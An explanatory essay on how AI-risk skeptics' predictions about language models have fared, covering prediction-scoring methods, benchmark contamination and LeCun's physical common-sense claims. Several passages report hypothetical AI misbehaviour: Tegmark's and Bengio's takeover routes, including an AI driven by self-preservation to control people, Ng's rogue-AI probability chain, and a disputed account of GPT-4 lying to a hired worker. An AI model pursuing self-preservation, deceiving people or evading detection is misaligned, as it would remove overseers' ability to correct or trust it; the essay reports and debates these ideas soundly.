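# How AI-risk skeptics' predictions about language models have turned out

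## Who made the predictions, and what they concluded about risk

Several prominent researchers have publicly predicted that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would never reason, plan, understand how physical objects behave, or reach human-level intelligence. Many of the same people also reject the idea that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person can hold either opinion without the other, though commentators tend to treat them as one.

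### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behavior comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then tune it to answer questions and follow instructions. Most LLMs are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it.

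A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever patterns led to a correct result. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, after some of the best-known predictions about LLMs, so it matters a lot whether a skeptic's "LLM" includes these later systems.

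An agent is a model plus software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by running code or using websites. Yann LeCun, one of the skeptics below, complains that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their actions. He wants AI to have a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people. A high score is direct evidence of how well a system does those tasks, but weaker evidence of the general ability the tasks are meant to test.

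Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the breadth of human ability, but people don't agree on how to test for it. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, while executives at OpenAI and Anthropic said their models were about to rival human intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

### Seven skeptics

LeCun is skeptical of both LLMs and AI risk. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often compared to a Nobel Prize for computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both now warn that AI could cause human extinction. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models. That gives him a financial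 interest in LLMs falling short, although he doubted them years before the company existed.

Yann LeCun said at Davos that LLMs would never achieve humanlike intelligence. He expects the alternative to take a while too. In April 2026 he told an audience that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path to it, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His position on extinction has hardly changed. He called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, according to Taylor (2023) in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. In October 2026 he said he did not worry about it "at all", according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

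Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who works on AI and cognitive science, holds similar views for somewhat different reasons. In interviews that The Hub published in 2023, she said that people learn about the world by intervening in it from infancy, and that much of what they learn is never written down. She thought a system trained passively on language could not have that kind of knowledge. She also said that such systems have no desires or agency, and that the harms she expects, such as more disinformation and bias, are far from existential. She had debated the AI researcher Stuart Russell on existential risk in February 2021, in an episode announced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

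François Chollet wrote Keras, a widely used programming library for neural networks, and designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test learning from a few examples. In a November 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued against the idea that a machine could improve itself at a runaway pace. His argument predates ChatGPT by five years and does not depend on what LLMs can do. He has since joined LeCun in warning that predictions of doom leave people anxious and passive, according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*.

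Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who formerly directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, made a similar argument earlier. In November 2014 he wrote that worrying about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years was a mistake, because people were confusing progress in one part of AI with progress towards a mind with its own intentions. He has also been a persistent critic of the excitement over LLMs.

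Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University specializes in automated planning and is a former president of AI's main scholarly society. He has argued since the early 2020s that LLMs cannot plan reliably by themselves, though they can be useful inside a larger system that checks their proposals. This argument is about capability and gives little basis for inferring his position on extinction.

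Andrew Ng is the clearest case of someone who dismisses the risk without relying much on limits to LLMs. He co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, was chief scientist of Baidu's AI group and taught machine learning to Sam Altman at Stanford, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. In June 2023, just after hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, Ng replied in an open letter, *Existential Risk?* (2023), that he struggled to see any meaningful risk of extinction from AI. He did accept other risks, including bias, job losses and concentrated power.

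He put numbers on his view that December, in testimony to a US Senate forum. There Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, broke an AI takeover within the next 100 years into steps:

1. A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to spot it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1%.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for example through nuclear weapons: less than 1%.

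Multiplying the three probabilities (0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01) gives one chance in 10 million. The calculation doesn't require LLMs to stay weak, and the first two steps rely on AI being capable. Ng gives the first a low probability because he thinks advanced systems are already smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law. The second assumes that capable AI would help catch the rogue system.

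The estimate's weak point is that it multiplies the figures together, which works only if each figure already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A system clever enough to obtain such weapons would presumably also be better at escaping notice. Ng called the estimate hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but insisted that the risk was vanishingly small. He had not softened his position by September 2026, when he described extinction warnings as "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

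Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for years that deep learning alone will not produce reliable intelligence. Yet in March 2023 he signed the open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). In May 2023 Marcus urged the US Senate to regulate AI. He thinks unreliable systems in wide use should be controlled, whether or not they ever become superhuman.

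However, Marcus does not think human extinction is imminent. In September 2026 he wrote, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus 2026), that machines are not trying to take over the world and will not be anytime soon. He granted that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but said he had never seen a convincing explanation of how it would kill every human. His view of near-term extinction is therefore fairly close to LeCun's, though the two are far apart on regulation.

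Capability skeptics hold that LLMs, or deep learning as currently practiced, cannot acquire some important ability, while risk skeptics hold that existential risk from AI is negligible, remote or easily managed. The years given below are for the statements on risk.

| | Risk skeptic | Wants AI restrained because of serious risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability skeptic** | LeCun (2023, 2026), Mitchell (2023), Chollet (2017), Brooks (2014) | Marcus (2023; in 2026 he rejected near-term extinction) |
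| **Argument does not rest on a ceiling for LLMs** | Ng (2023, 2026) | Bengio and Max Tegmark (2023) |

Kambhampati belongs in the upper row but in neither column. The lower right cell is the view the risk skeptics argue against, and some of the other people in it give high odds of human extinction. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes it, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

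### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, four researchers debated the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Bengio, who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, and Tegmark, an MIT professor who had helped lead the call for a pause, argued for it. LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four beforehand, and The Hub published the interviews.

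Tegmark described three routes to disaster. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human ones, as people have driven species extinct as a by-product of making money. Somebody might use a powerful AI to kill people. Or companies, armies and governments that hand decisions to AI might outcompete those that don't, until humans are neither needed nor in control.

Bengio worried that self-preservation, which helps a system achieve almost any goal, could easily lead an AI to control its environment, including people. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous in itself. He agreed that current systems lacked some ingredients, which he called "System 2" (roughly, slow and deliberate thought), and said that finding them might take a few years or decades. Even 20 years would worry him, he said, given how slowly governments had responded to climate change. His argument therefore does not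 depend on the capability skeptics being wrong about the LLMs of 2023.

LeCun replied that AI safety is an engineering problem like the safety of turbojets, and that nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, before the design existed. He thought machines would not want to dominate unless someone built that desire into them. But he conceded to Griffiths that autoregressive LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if scaling them up ever produced human-level intelligence. He did not believe it would, and he expected such models to disappear within five years, replaced by systems that are easier to control and can perhaps reason and plan.

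Mitchell attributed much of the alarm to reporting that left out the people involved. Her example was a *New York Times* account in which GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to block bots, and had lied to that worker. She found that a person had suggested hiring someone and had done all the typing, and that the model could not access the web. The only threat she found plausible was a malicious person using AI, and she doubted that AI gave such people a uniquely powerful weapon. She added that complex societies are resilient as well as fragile.

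The two opponents of the motion, LeCun and Mitchell, disagreed about whether AI could surpass human ability in the foreseeable future. According to a table of the four positions in Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), LeCun accepted that this was possible, though important elements were still missing, while Mitchell denied it. The table needs some care because von Wendt openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and Bengio had to correct an entry that presented his 10% to 50% estimate for superhuman AI as an estimate of existential risk.

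Munk Debates declares the side that gains votes the winner. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. Afterwards the split was 64% to 36%, so LeCun and Mitchell won narrowly, with a swing of three points (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). The voting system broke down at the end, and the organizers collected the final votes by email without publishing how many people replied. An earlier tally had shown 61% to 39%. Munk Debates (2023) also carried a summary saying that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but more people may have done so, because those who moved in opposite directions cancel out in a net swing. Nearly two thirds of those who voted after the debate still saw an existential threat.

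LeCun and Mitchell based some of their reassurance that day on what AI could not do. LeCun said it was hard enough to keep the best AI system running for an hour without a crash, so such systems were not about to take over the world. Mitchell rejected the idea that people would gradually hand all their decisions to machines, partly because she did not expect AI to become capable and autonomous enough in the near future. When a skeptic cites a limit of LLMs as a reason not to worry, how well such limits have held up directly affects how reassuring the argument is.

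## How to turn a public remark into a claim that can be scored

Skeptics made most of their predictions about LLMs in interviews, talks and social media posts, usually without a deadline or any test of success. Anyone grading them has to fill in what they left out, and a grader who already knows how things turned out can easily do that in a way that suits one side. It helps to follow the same steps for every remark:

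1. Find the original words and their date. Headlines and opponents' paraphrases often drop a qualification such as "current" or "on their own".
2. State the task, the scope (the class of systems the claim covers), the deadline if there was one, and the strength. A single success refutes "never". If it comes before 2029 it also refutes "not by 2029", but someone who said "unlikely" can be surprised once without having been unreasonable.
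3. Fix a resolution rule, meaning the test that decides whether the prediction came true. Ideally both sides agree on it in advance. For an old remark, the grader should derive it from the original words before looking at any results.
4. Find the earliest system that meets the rule, and check that it falls within the scope. Its date shows how long the claim lasted. If the system already existed when the person spoke, the remark was a mistake about the present rather than a failed prediction.
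5. Assign a verdict.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Failed | Events contradicted the claim as stated, within its scope and before any deadline had saved it. |
| Held | The deadline passed and the claim was true. |
| Held so far | Nothing has contradicted the claim, but no deadline has passed. |
| Narrowed | The claim is true only on a smaller scope than the person stated. |
| Untestable | The words are too vague to support a resolution rule. |

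Before the Munk Debate, LeCun said that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years. This remark is easier to score than most because it has a date (June 2023), a deadline (June 2028) and a clear scope, which includes reasoning models because they also produce one token at a time. It is harder to decide what counts as disappearing. One reasonable rule is that the prediction fails if the most widely used chatbots in June 2028 are still autoregressive. LeCun might prefer a different rule, but he would need to propose it before the deadline.

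A public remark is much easier to score if it includes a number. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes a prediction that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score it reports is 37.2%, so the forecast failed.

A precise grading rule can still test the wrong claim. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) publishes a target date, a grading rule, dated evidence and a history of changes for each prediction. One entry covers Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site grades this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But hospitals could keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better. The headcount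 is therefore good evidence against Hinton's advice but much weaker evidence about his prediction. The site uses AI models to check its verdicts, and it is more useful as a template for grading predictions than as an authority on how they turned out.

A claim that something will never happen can be refuted at any time but never confirmed, so the best possible verdict is "held so far". How much that counts in the claim's favor depends on how long it has lasted and how hard people have tried to refute it. Brooks avoids this problem by publishing dated predictions, which he grades himself, but few other skeptics do. A prediction that AI won't cause human extinction is even harder to score, because nobody would be left to record its failure. Remarks about what LLMs can do are much easier to check.

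### Test questions that leak

Suppose a skeptic publishes a question that a model got wrong, and the next year's model gets it right. The new model may have gained the ability the question was meant to test, or its training data may have contained the question and its answer. Researchers call the second possibility contamination.

Benchmark questions can get into training data when a developer's software copies the benchmark from the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions as sources. Removing exact copies does not solve this, because a paraphrase can keep the structure of the problem. Restricting access to a benchmark helps only partly. People copy released benchmarks into forums and other datasets, and even restricted ones can leak indirectly, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*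 (2026).

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports clear signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with known fixes. Researchers tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem's wording, for at least some tasks.

The same audit found errors that made models look worse than they were. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. A skeptic's prediction can therefore seem to fail because of leaked answers, or seem to hold because of a bad test.

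*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The researchers tested base models, which have not yet been tuned into chatbots. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

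The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models compared. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some of those questions anyway. But DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points, so contamination does not explain every high score.

The usual remedy for leaked test questions is to write new variants that change the details but require the same ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared 89 programming tasks with versions that had altered requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both models were probably partly fitted to the original versions. But they still solved most of the altered ones, so a skeptic who had said that no LLM could do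 such work would be wrong on both sets.

Researchers can also write new problems from scratch. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a memorization test in which a model has to fill in a missing part of a question that can't be worked out from the rest. Three leading models from 2026 guessed correctly much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. A fair test of a skeptic's sample question would use many new versions of it, because a single right answer might be luck.

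### Choosing which predictions to grade

Most people come across failed predictions in lists of famous blunders, which include only predictions that were wrong. Someone who got 480 predictions right and 20 wrong would look hopeless in such a list. In a 2022 review of futurists, the programmer and blogger Dan Luu described the reverse trick of making 500 predictions, getting 20 right and then talking only about the 20. People often repeat the best-known remarks about LLMs because those remarks turned out to be wrong, so the share that failed is a poor guide to how often skeptics are wrong in general.

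For that review, Luu took forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of picking them himself. He graded predictions as written. A near miss counted as a miss, a claim with two parts joined by "and" needed both to be true, and he left vague claims unscored. None of the futurists with enough clear predictions to score was right more than 10% of the time. Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting ever faster technological progress, got 4 of 59 predictions right (7%) on a list that a business associate had cited as showing 86% accuracy. Luu chose the forecasters who did better, such as the programmer Steve Yegge at about 50%, from memory, and he warned that this could bias the comparison.

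In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) had graded a partly different set of forecasters less strictly and judged them more favorably. He left near misses out of the count, while Luu thought they should count as misses. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky conceded that no clear numerical line separates a fine record from a bad one. Strict grading works well for checking a boast like Kurzweil's but less well for measuring insight, because someone who is right about a technology but two years off on the date gets the same zero as someone who is completely wrong.

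Luu turned to AI in 2026 with *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*. Zitron writes a popular newsletter attacking the AI industry and also works as a publicist, mostly for technology clients, according to Longreads (2025). He is not a researcher, and many of his predictions are about companies and money.

Luu began the review after seeing a Reddit post that listed Zitron's failures, and he wondered whether its author had picked the worst ones. He therefore asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He sometimes rejected ChatGPT's reading of a post, usually when that reading would have made Zitron wrong. He dropped claims that were impossible to refute, almost certain to be true, or not yet due. He also left out false statements about the present, such as Zitron's remark in December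 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year".

The original wording of a prediction can change how it should be scored. The Reddit post marked Zitron wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. But he had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this claim out and did not count it as a success either, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

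The predictions that Luu could grade had generally failed. Zitron had said that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google should fire its chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million users by the end of the year. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. He had also said repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 that, for fundamental reasons, LLMs could not improve further. Luu found that most of the predictions Zitron made after November 2025 were either impossible to refute or not yet due.

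Luu disclosed that he doesn't work for an AI company and has no particular stake in one beyond index funds and some early-stage investments. He had ChatGPT and Claude check the draft, and he corrected an entry after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably meant GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. Still, he did all the grading himself, with obvious contempt for Zitron, and he suggested that a team of independent graders would do it better. Many of the predictions also follow from one belief, that AI had stopped improving and its business would collapse, so their failures are not independent. A poor record for Zitron is no evidence about LeCun or Mitchell, who are making different arguments.

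### Fair and unfair rescues

When a prediction fails, its defenders often reply that it meant something narrower. Sometimes they are right. Kambhampati limited his claim to LLMs planning by themselves, so a larger system in which other software checks their plans does not refute him. Suppose someone had instead said that no system built on an LLM would ever plan, and then answered the same example by saying that they had only meant LLMs alone. The verdict would be "narrowed" if LLMs alone still could not plan, and "failed" if they could. Critics of the skeptics cannot change the wording either, for example by dropping "by themselves" to make Kambhampati easier to refute.

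A claim that a skeptic made about "LLMs" in 2022 is harder to score against reasoning models, which the skeptic could not have had in mind. The reason the skeptic gave at the time can often settle whether the claim covers them. A skeptic who thought that a system could not learn some ability from text alone can fairly object that reasoning models also learn by trial and error. That objection fails if the skeptic thought the problem was producing one token at a time, because reasoning models do that too.

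A skeptic may also change the task once a model solves it, saying that the original puzzle never measured real understanding. That is fair if they said so beforehand, or if the model solves the published version but fails on new variants. Otherwise, any harder task they propose is a new prediction with a new date, and even if it proves correct, the original prediction has still failed.

Luu found cruder defenses of Zitron. Some defenders denied that he had ever said LLMs could not improve. Others said that he was just early. Being early could be a reasonable defense of a forecast that share prices will crash, but not of a forecast that models will stop improving in 2024, because they have already improved. A forecaster can also move the deadline. Luu gives the example of Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.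 When this did not happen, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

### Scoring confidence

A verdict of "failed" does not separate a person who was almost certain from one who leaned slightly the wrong way. If both gave probabilities, the Brier score does. For a single yes-or-no prediction it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and the outcome is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who is 95% confident that an event will not happen is giving it a probability of 0.05, so if it does happen they score (0.05 − 1)², or 0.9025.

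| Confidence that the event will not happen | Score if it does not | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Forecasters cannot expect to gain by exaggerating. Someone who believes the chance of an event is q but announces p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q.

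Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the method for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores are twice as large as those above. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, while saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.42. Brier warned that forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them deceive only themselves.

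People can easily improve their average Brier score by making safe predictions. Someone who is wrong once at 95% confidence and right 99 times at 99.99% averages about 0.009, which looks excellent. Luu makes this point about near-tautologies like the one about OpenAI's finances. Averages are therefore comparable only between people who answered similar questions.

Few skeptics attached probabilities to their remarks about LLMs, although the odds someone accepts in a bet imply a probability. Converting words into probabilities involves a lot of guesswork. Luu put some of Zitron's statements at 99.9999% confidence or higher, but that is Luu's reading of angry prose. A more charitable reader could choose a much lower figure, which would give Zitron a much better score.

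## The claim that text cannot teach physical common sense

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcast host Lex Fridman that learning the basic physics of the world was problem number one for AI, and he ranked whatever separates humans from other primates at number 634. He thought text contained too little physical common sense, the everyday knowledge that lets people predict what objects will do, for a machine to learn it from text.

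LeCun gave the example of an object on a table. When someone pushes the table, the object moves too, which is obvious to everybody. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that a machine trained on text, however powerful, even "your GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

### The object on the table

The task is to say what happens to the object. The claim covers any system trained only on text, whatever its size, and LeCun set no deadline. He hedges the premise about what people have written with "I believe", but he doesn't hedge the conclusion. It is reasonable to count the prediction as wrong if a text-trained model correctly answers the original question and most new versions of it. Some of the new versions should have a different answer, since a ball may roll and a hard jerk can leave the object behind.

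GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered LeCun's question correctly. It probably didn't learn the answer from the interview, because most of its training data ended in September 2021. But GPT-4 could also take images as input, so a strict grader could say it falls outside the claim's scope. Tests of its predecessor GPT-3, which learned from text alone, are better evidence of what text can teach.

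### The prompts that Marcus and Davis tried

In January 2020 Marcus published simple prompts that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had failed. A tester typed the start of a passage and the model continued it. One prompt described two trophies on a table and then the addition of another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus concluded that the model's knowledge was superficial and unreliable, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Later that year, in *MIT Technology Review*, he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reported similar failures by GPT-3.

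The blogger Scott Alexander reran many of these prompts in 2022 on a newer version of GPT-3 and published the answers in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. GPT-2 had failed nine of them, and the newer model got between five and seven of those right, depending on how strict the marking is. The original GPT-3 had failed another six, and Alexander gave the newer model 4.5 out of 6 on those. Six of the 15 prompts are paraphrased here, and the first two come from the GPT-2 set.

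| Situation | Model tested in 2020 | Newer GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| A water bottle breaks and all the water comes out. What is left? | 6 to 8 drops of beer | About a third of a liter of water |
| Someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home. Where are the keys? | In a tower in England | In their purse |
| A dining table is too wide for a doorway. How can it get through? | Cut the door in half | Take the legs off the table |
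| Someone has not yet collected their clothes from the dry cleaner. Where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's |
| Someone adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice and is thirsty. What next? | They drink it and die | They sip it to check the taste |
| Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. Why was that a bad idea? | It kept falling on the floor, which led to the founding of a cremation association | The ash made the lemonade more bitter |

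The newer model gave two clearly wrong answers in the GPT-2 set, about the bottle and the keys, and both concerned where physical things end up. Alexander blamed most of the remaining errors on wording. When he asked about the keys as a direct question, the model correctly put them on the table in the bar. Wording explains the bottle error less well, because the prompt had already said all the water came out.

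The scores probably exaggerate the improvement somewhat. Alexander reran only prompts that an older model had failed, and LLMs can give different answers on different tries, so the older model might also have got a few right the second time. He did guard against leaked answers by also trying a similar example for each GPT-2 prompt.

Still, the newer GPT-3 had learned from text that removing a table's legs can help get it through a doorway. People write about moving furniture, and a model can learn a lot about how tables behave from sentences that weren't written to explain it. LeCun overlooked this when he assumed that a fact nobody spells out must be missing from text. The GPT-3 result and GPT-4's correct answer together justify a verdict of "failed" on the table example, although a text-only model correctly answering LeCun's exact question and many variants of it would be better evidence.

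Marcus, by contrast, was right about GPT-2, and he was mostly describing that model, not predicting what later ones would never do. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an influential 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, argues that skeptics have claimed year after year that deep learning won't be able to do something and have quickly been proven wrong. That description fits the table example, but it fits Marcus's articles less well because he mainly complained that nobody could rely on the answers.

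On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander granted that Marcus might be right that GPT models lack some important kind of intelligence, but argued that the published failures could not be evidence of this if the next model fixed them. He went further in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a post on the same site, where he understood Marcus to be arguing that nobody with a world model would make such ridiculous mistakes. Alexander replied that people have world models only in the loose sense that they have utility functions, the consistent rankings of outcomes that economists use to describe choices. If so, a silly mistake shows only that a language model's picture of the world is patchy, not that it has none.

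### Mistakes that later models still make

Davis later asked ChatGPT whether an object would fit inside a container, and it answered incorrectly. In a written exchange with Vijay Saraswat, also a computer scientist, Davis called the wrong answer good but not decisive evidence that ChatGPT's grasp of relative size was "not robust or reliable". Saraswat thought a single prompt and response established nothing. He is right that one failure can't refute an ability, but Davis was disputing its reliability, which is better measured by how often a model fails across many such questions.

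Similar mistakes still turned up in 2026. That April, slhck.info's *That Time ChatGPT Thought You Can Change a Bike Tube Without Removing the Wheel* (2026) described a cyclist's argument with ChatGPT about replacing an inner tube. The tube is a closed ring and the axle holds the wheel in the frame, so the wheel has to come off unless someone cuts the tube or breaks the wheel. ChatGPT repeatedly disagreed, claiming that one could feed the new tube in bit by bit and that the tube became circular only once inflated. One anecdote doesn't give an error rate, but this is the kind of mistake one would expect from LeCun's argument, since ChatGPT wrote fluently about tubes and hubs while getting the tube's shape wrong.

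### The gear puzzle

LeCun posed a harder test of the same kind in 2023. Seven axles are evenly spaced around a circle, and each carries a gear that meshes with the gears on both sides. If gear 3 turns clockwise, which way does gear 7 turn?

Neighboring gears must turn in opposite directions. If gear 3 turns clockwise, gear 7 would have to turn clockwise counting four steps through gears 4, 5 and 6, but counterclockwise counting three steps through gears 2 and 1. It can't do both, so the gears lock, as they do in any closed ring with an odd number of gears.

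GPT-4 at first named a direction, which was wrong. It found the right answer after a user told it to work carefully and step by step, and added that the puzzle came from Yann LeCun, who doubted the power of AIs like it. The new prompt contained no information about gears, so GPT-4 must already have had the knowledge it needed. However, the prompt did hint that the question contained a trap. The user also knew that the first answer was wrong, and someone without the solution would not have known to ask again.

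The puzzle is also a weaker test of LeCun's argument than the table example, because it mainly tests reasoning. Many books explain that meshed gears turn in opposite directions, and the model had to apply that rule all the way around the ring and notice the contradiction.

### How much data a child takes in

LeCun has kept the broader claim. In an interview clip that circulated in November 2026, he said that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He supported it with a calculation:

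1. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the public text on the internet.
2. A token takes up about three bytes, which gives 60 to 90 terabytes. LeCun rounds this to 100.
3. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second. Multiplying these gives about 115 terabytes, which he also rounds to 100.
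4. By the age of four, then, a child has taken in as much data through sight alone as the largest models get from text.
5. Text covers only a narrow, abstract part of what people know, so a system trained on nothing else lacks a solid sense of physics, cause and effect, and space.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the child and the model about the same amount of data. Dina reported that LeCun had put the point more strongly in July 2026, telling a conference in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The calculation alone can't support that claim, because if the number of bytes determined what a system learns, a model trained on 100 terabytes of text should know about as much as the child.

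Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By LeCun's figures, a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text. Most of that data is repetitive, whereas people usually write things down because they seem worth telling. Children born blind also learn that objects fall and that a table supports what is on it, without the visual data LeCun counts. Nobody knows how many bytes physical common sense takes. When Fridman asked in 2022 how much knowledge a house cat needs, LeCun wasn't sure how to measure it, though he noted that it fits into about 800 million neurons.

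So the argument depends on the fifth step, which concerns the kind of data, not the amount. LeCun's case is stronger here. A child sees thousands of things fall, and also drops them, pushes them and feels them push back. Like Mitchell, he thinks learning what causes what probably requires acting in the world, which a blind child also does. Text can describe the results of an action, but a model that learns only from text can't choose an action to get information it lacks.

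The November claim has held so far, since no text-only model has the full range of human abilities. That is not very strong evidence for the claim, because leading developers now also train on images and are not really trying to refute it. The claim is also much harder to refute than the table example, because text could easily teach a model that objects move with tables and still be insufficient for human-level intelligence.

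### Models that also train on images and video

A defender of LeCun could fairly say that his claim about text doesn't cover models trained on images. But then neither the successes of those models nor their mistakes, including ChatGPT's trouble with the bicycle, count as evidence for or against his claim.

LeCun doesn't rely on this defense, because he expects most such models to fall short too. In 2024 he told the *Financial Times* that LLMs "do not understand the physical world", according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence*. That claim can't be tested until someone says what would count as understanding. He gave a more specific reason in a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026). Developers cut images and video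 into small squares, turn each square into something like a word, and train a huge model to predict the next few frames. LeCun said of this method, "Frankly, it doesn't work that well."

He thinks the trouble lies in what the model has to predict. The number of possible next words is limited, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video, because most of the details are unpredictable. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has one part that turns its input into a simplified description and another that predicts how the description will change. Developers train both together so that the description leaves out whatever can't be predicted, much as the gas laws relate pressure to temperature without following each molecule. The main difficulty is that the first part can end up giving every scene the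 same description, which is easy to predict but useless.

This is a claim about how a model learns, and it would apply even to a model trained on every video on the internet. Video may not be enough for LeCun's alternative either. The title of a 2025 opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, raises that possibility. If that is right, comparing terabytes of text with terabytes of visual data leaves out something important.

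### Answering questions and acting

Every test so far asked a model to describe what would happen. Someone can know that a full cup spills when it tips and still be bad at carrying one. Acting also requires estimating positions from a changing view, choosing a movement and correcting it when it goes wrong.

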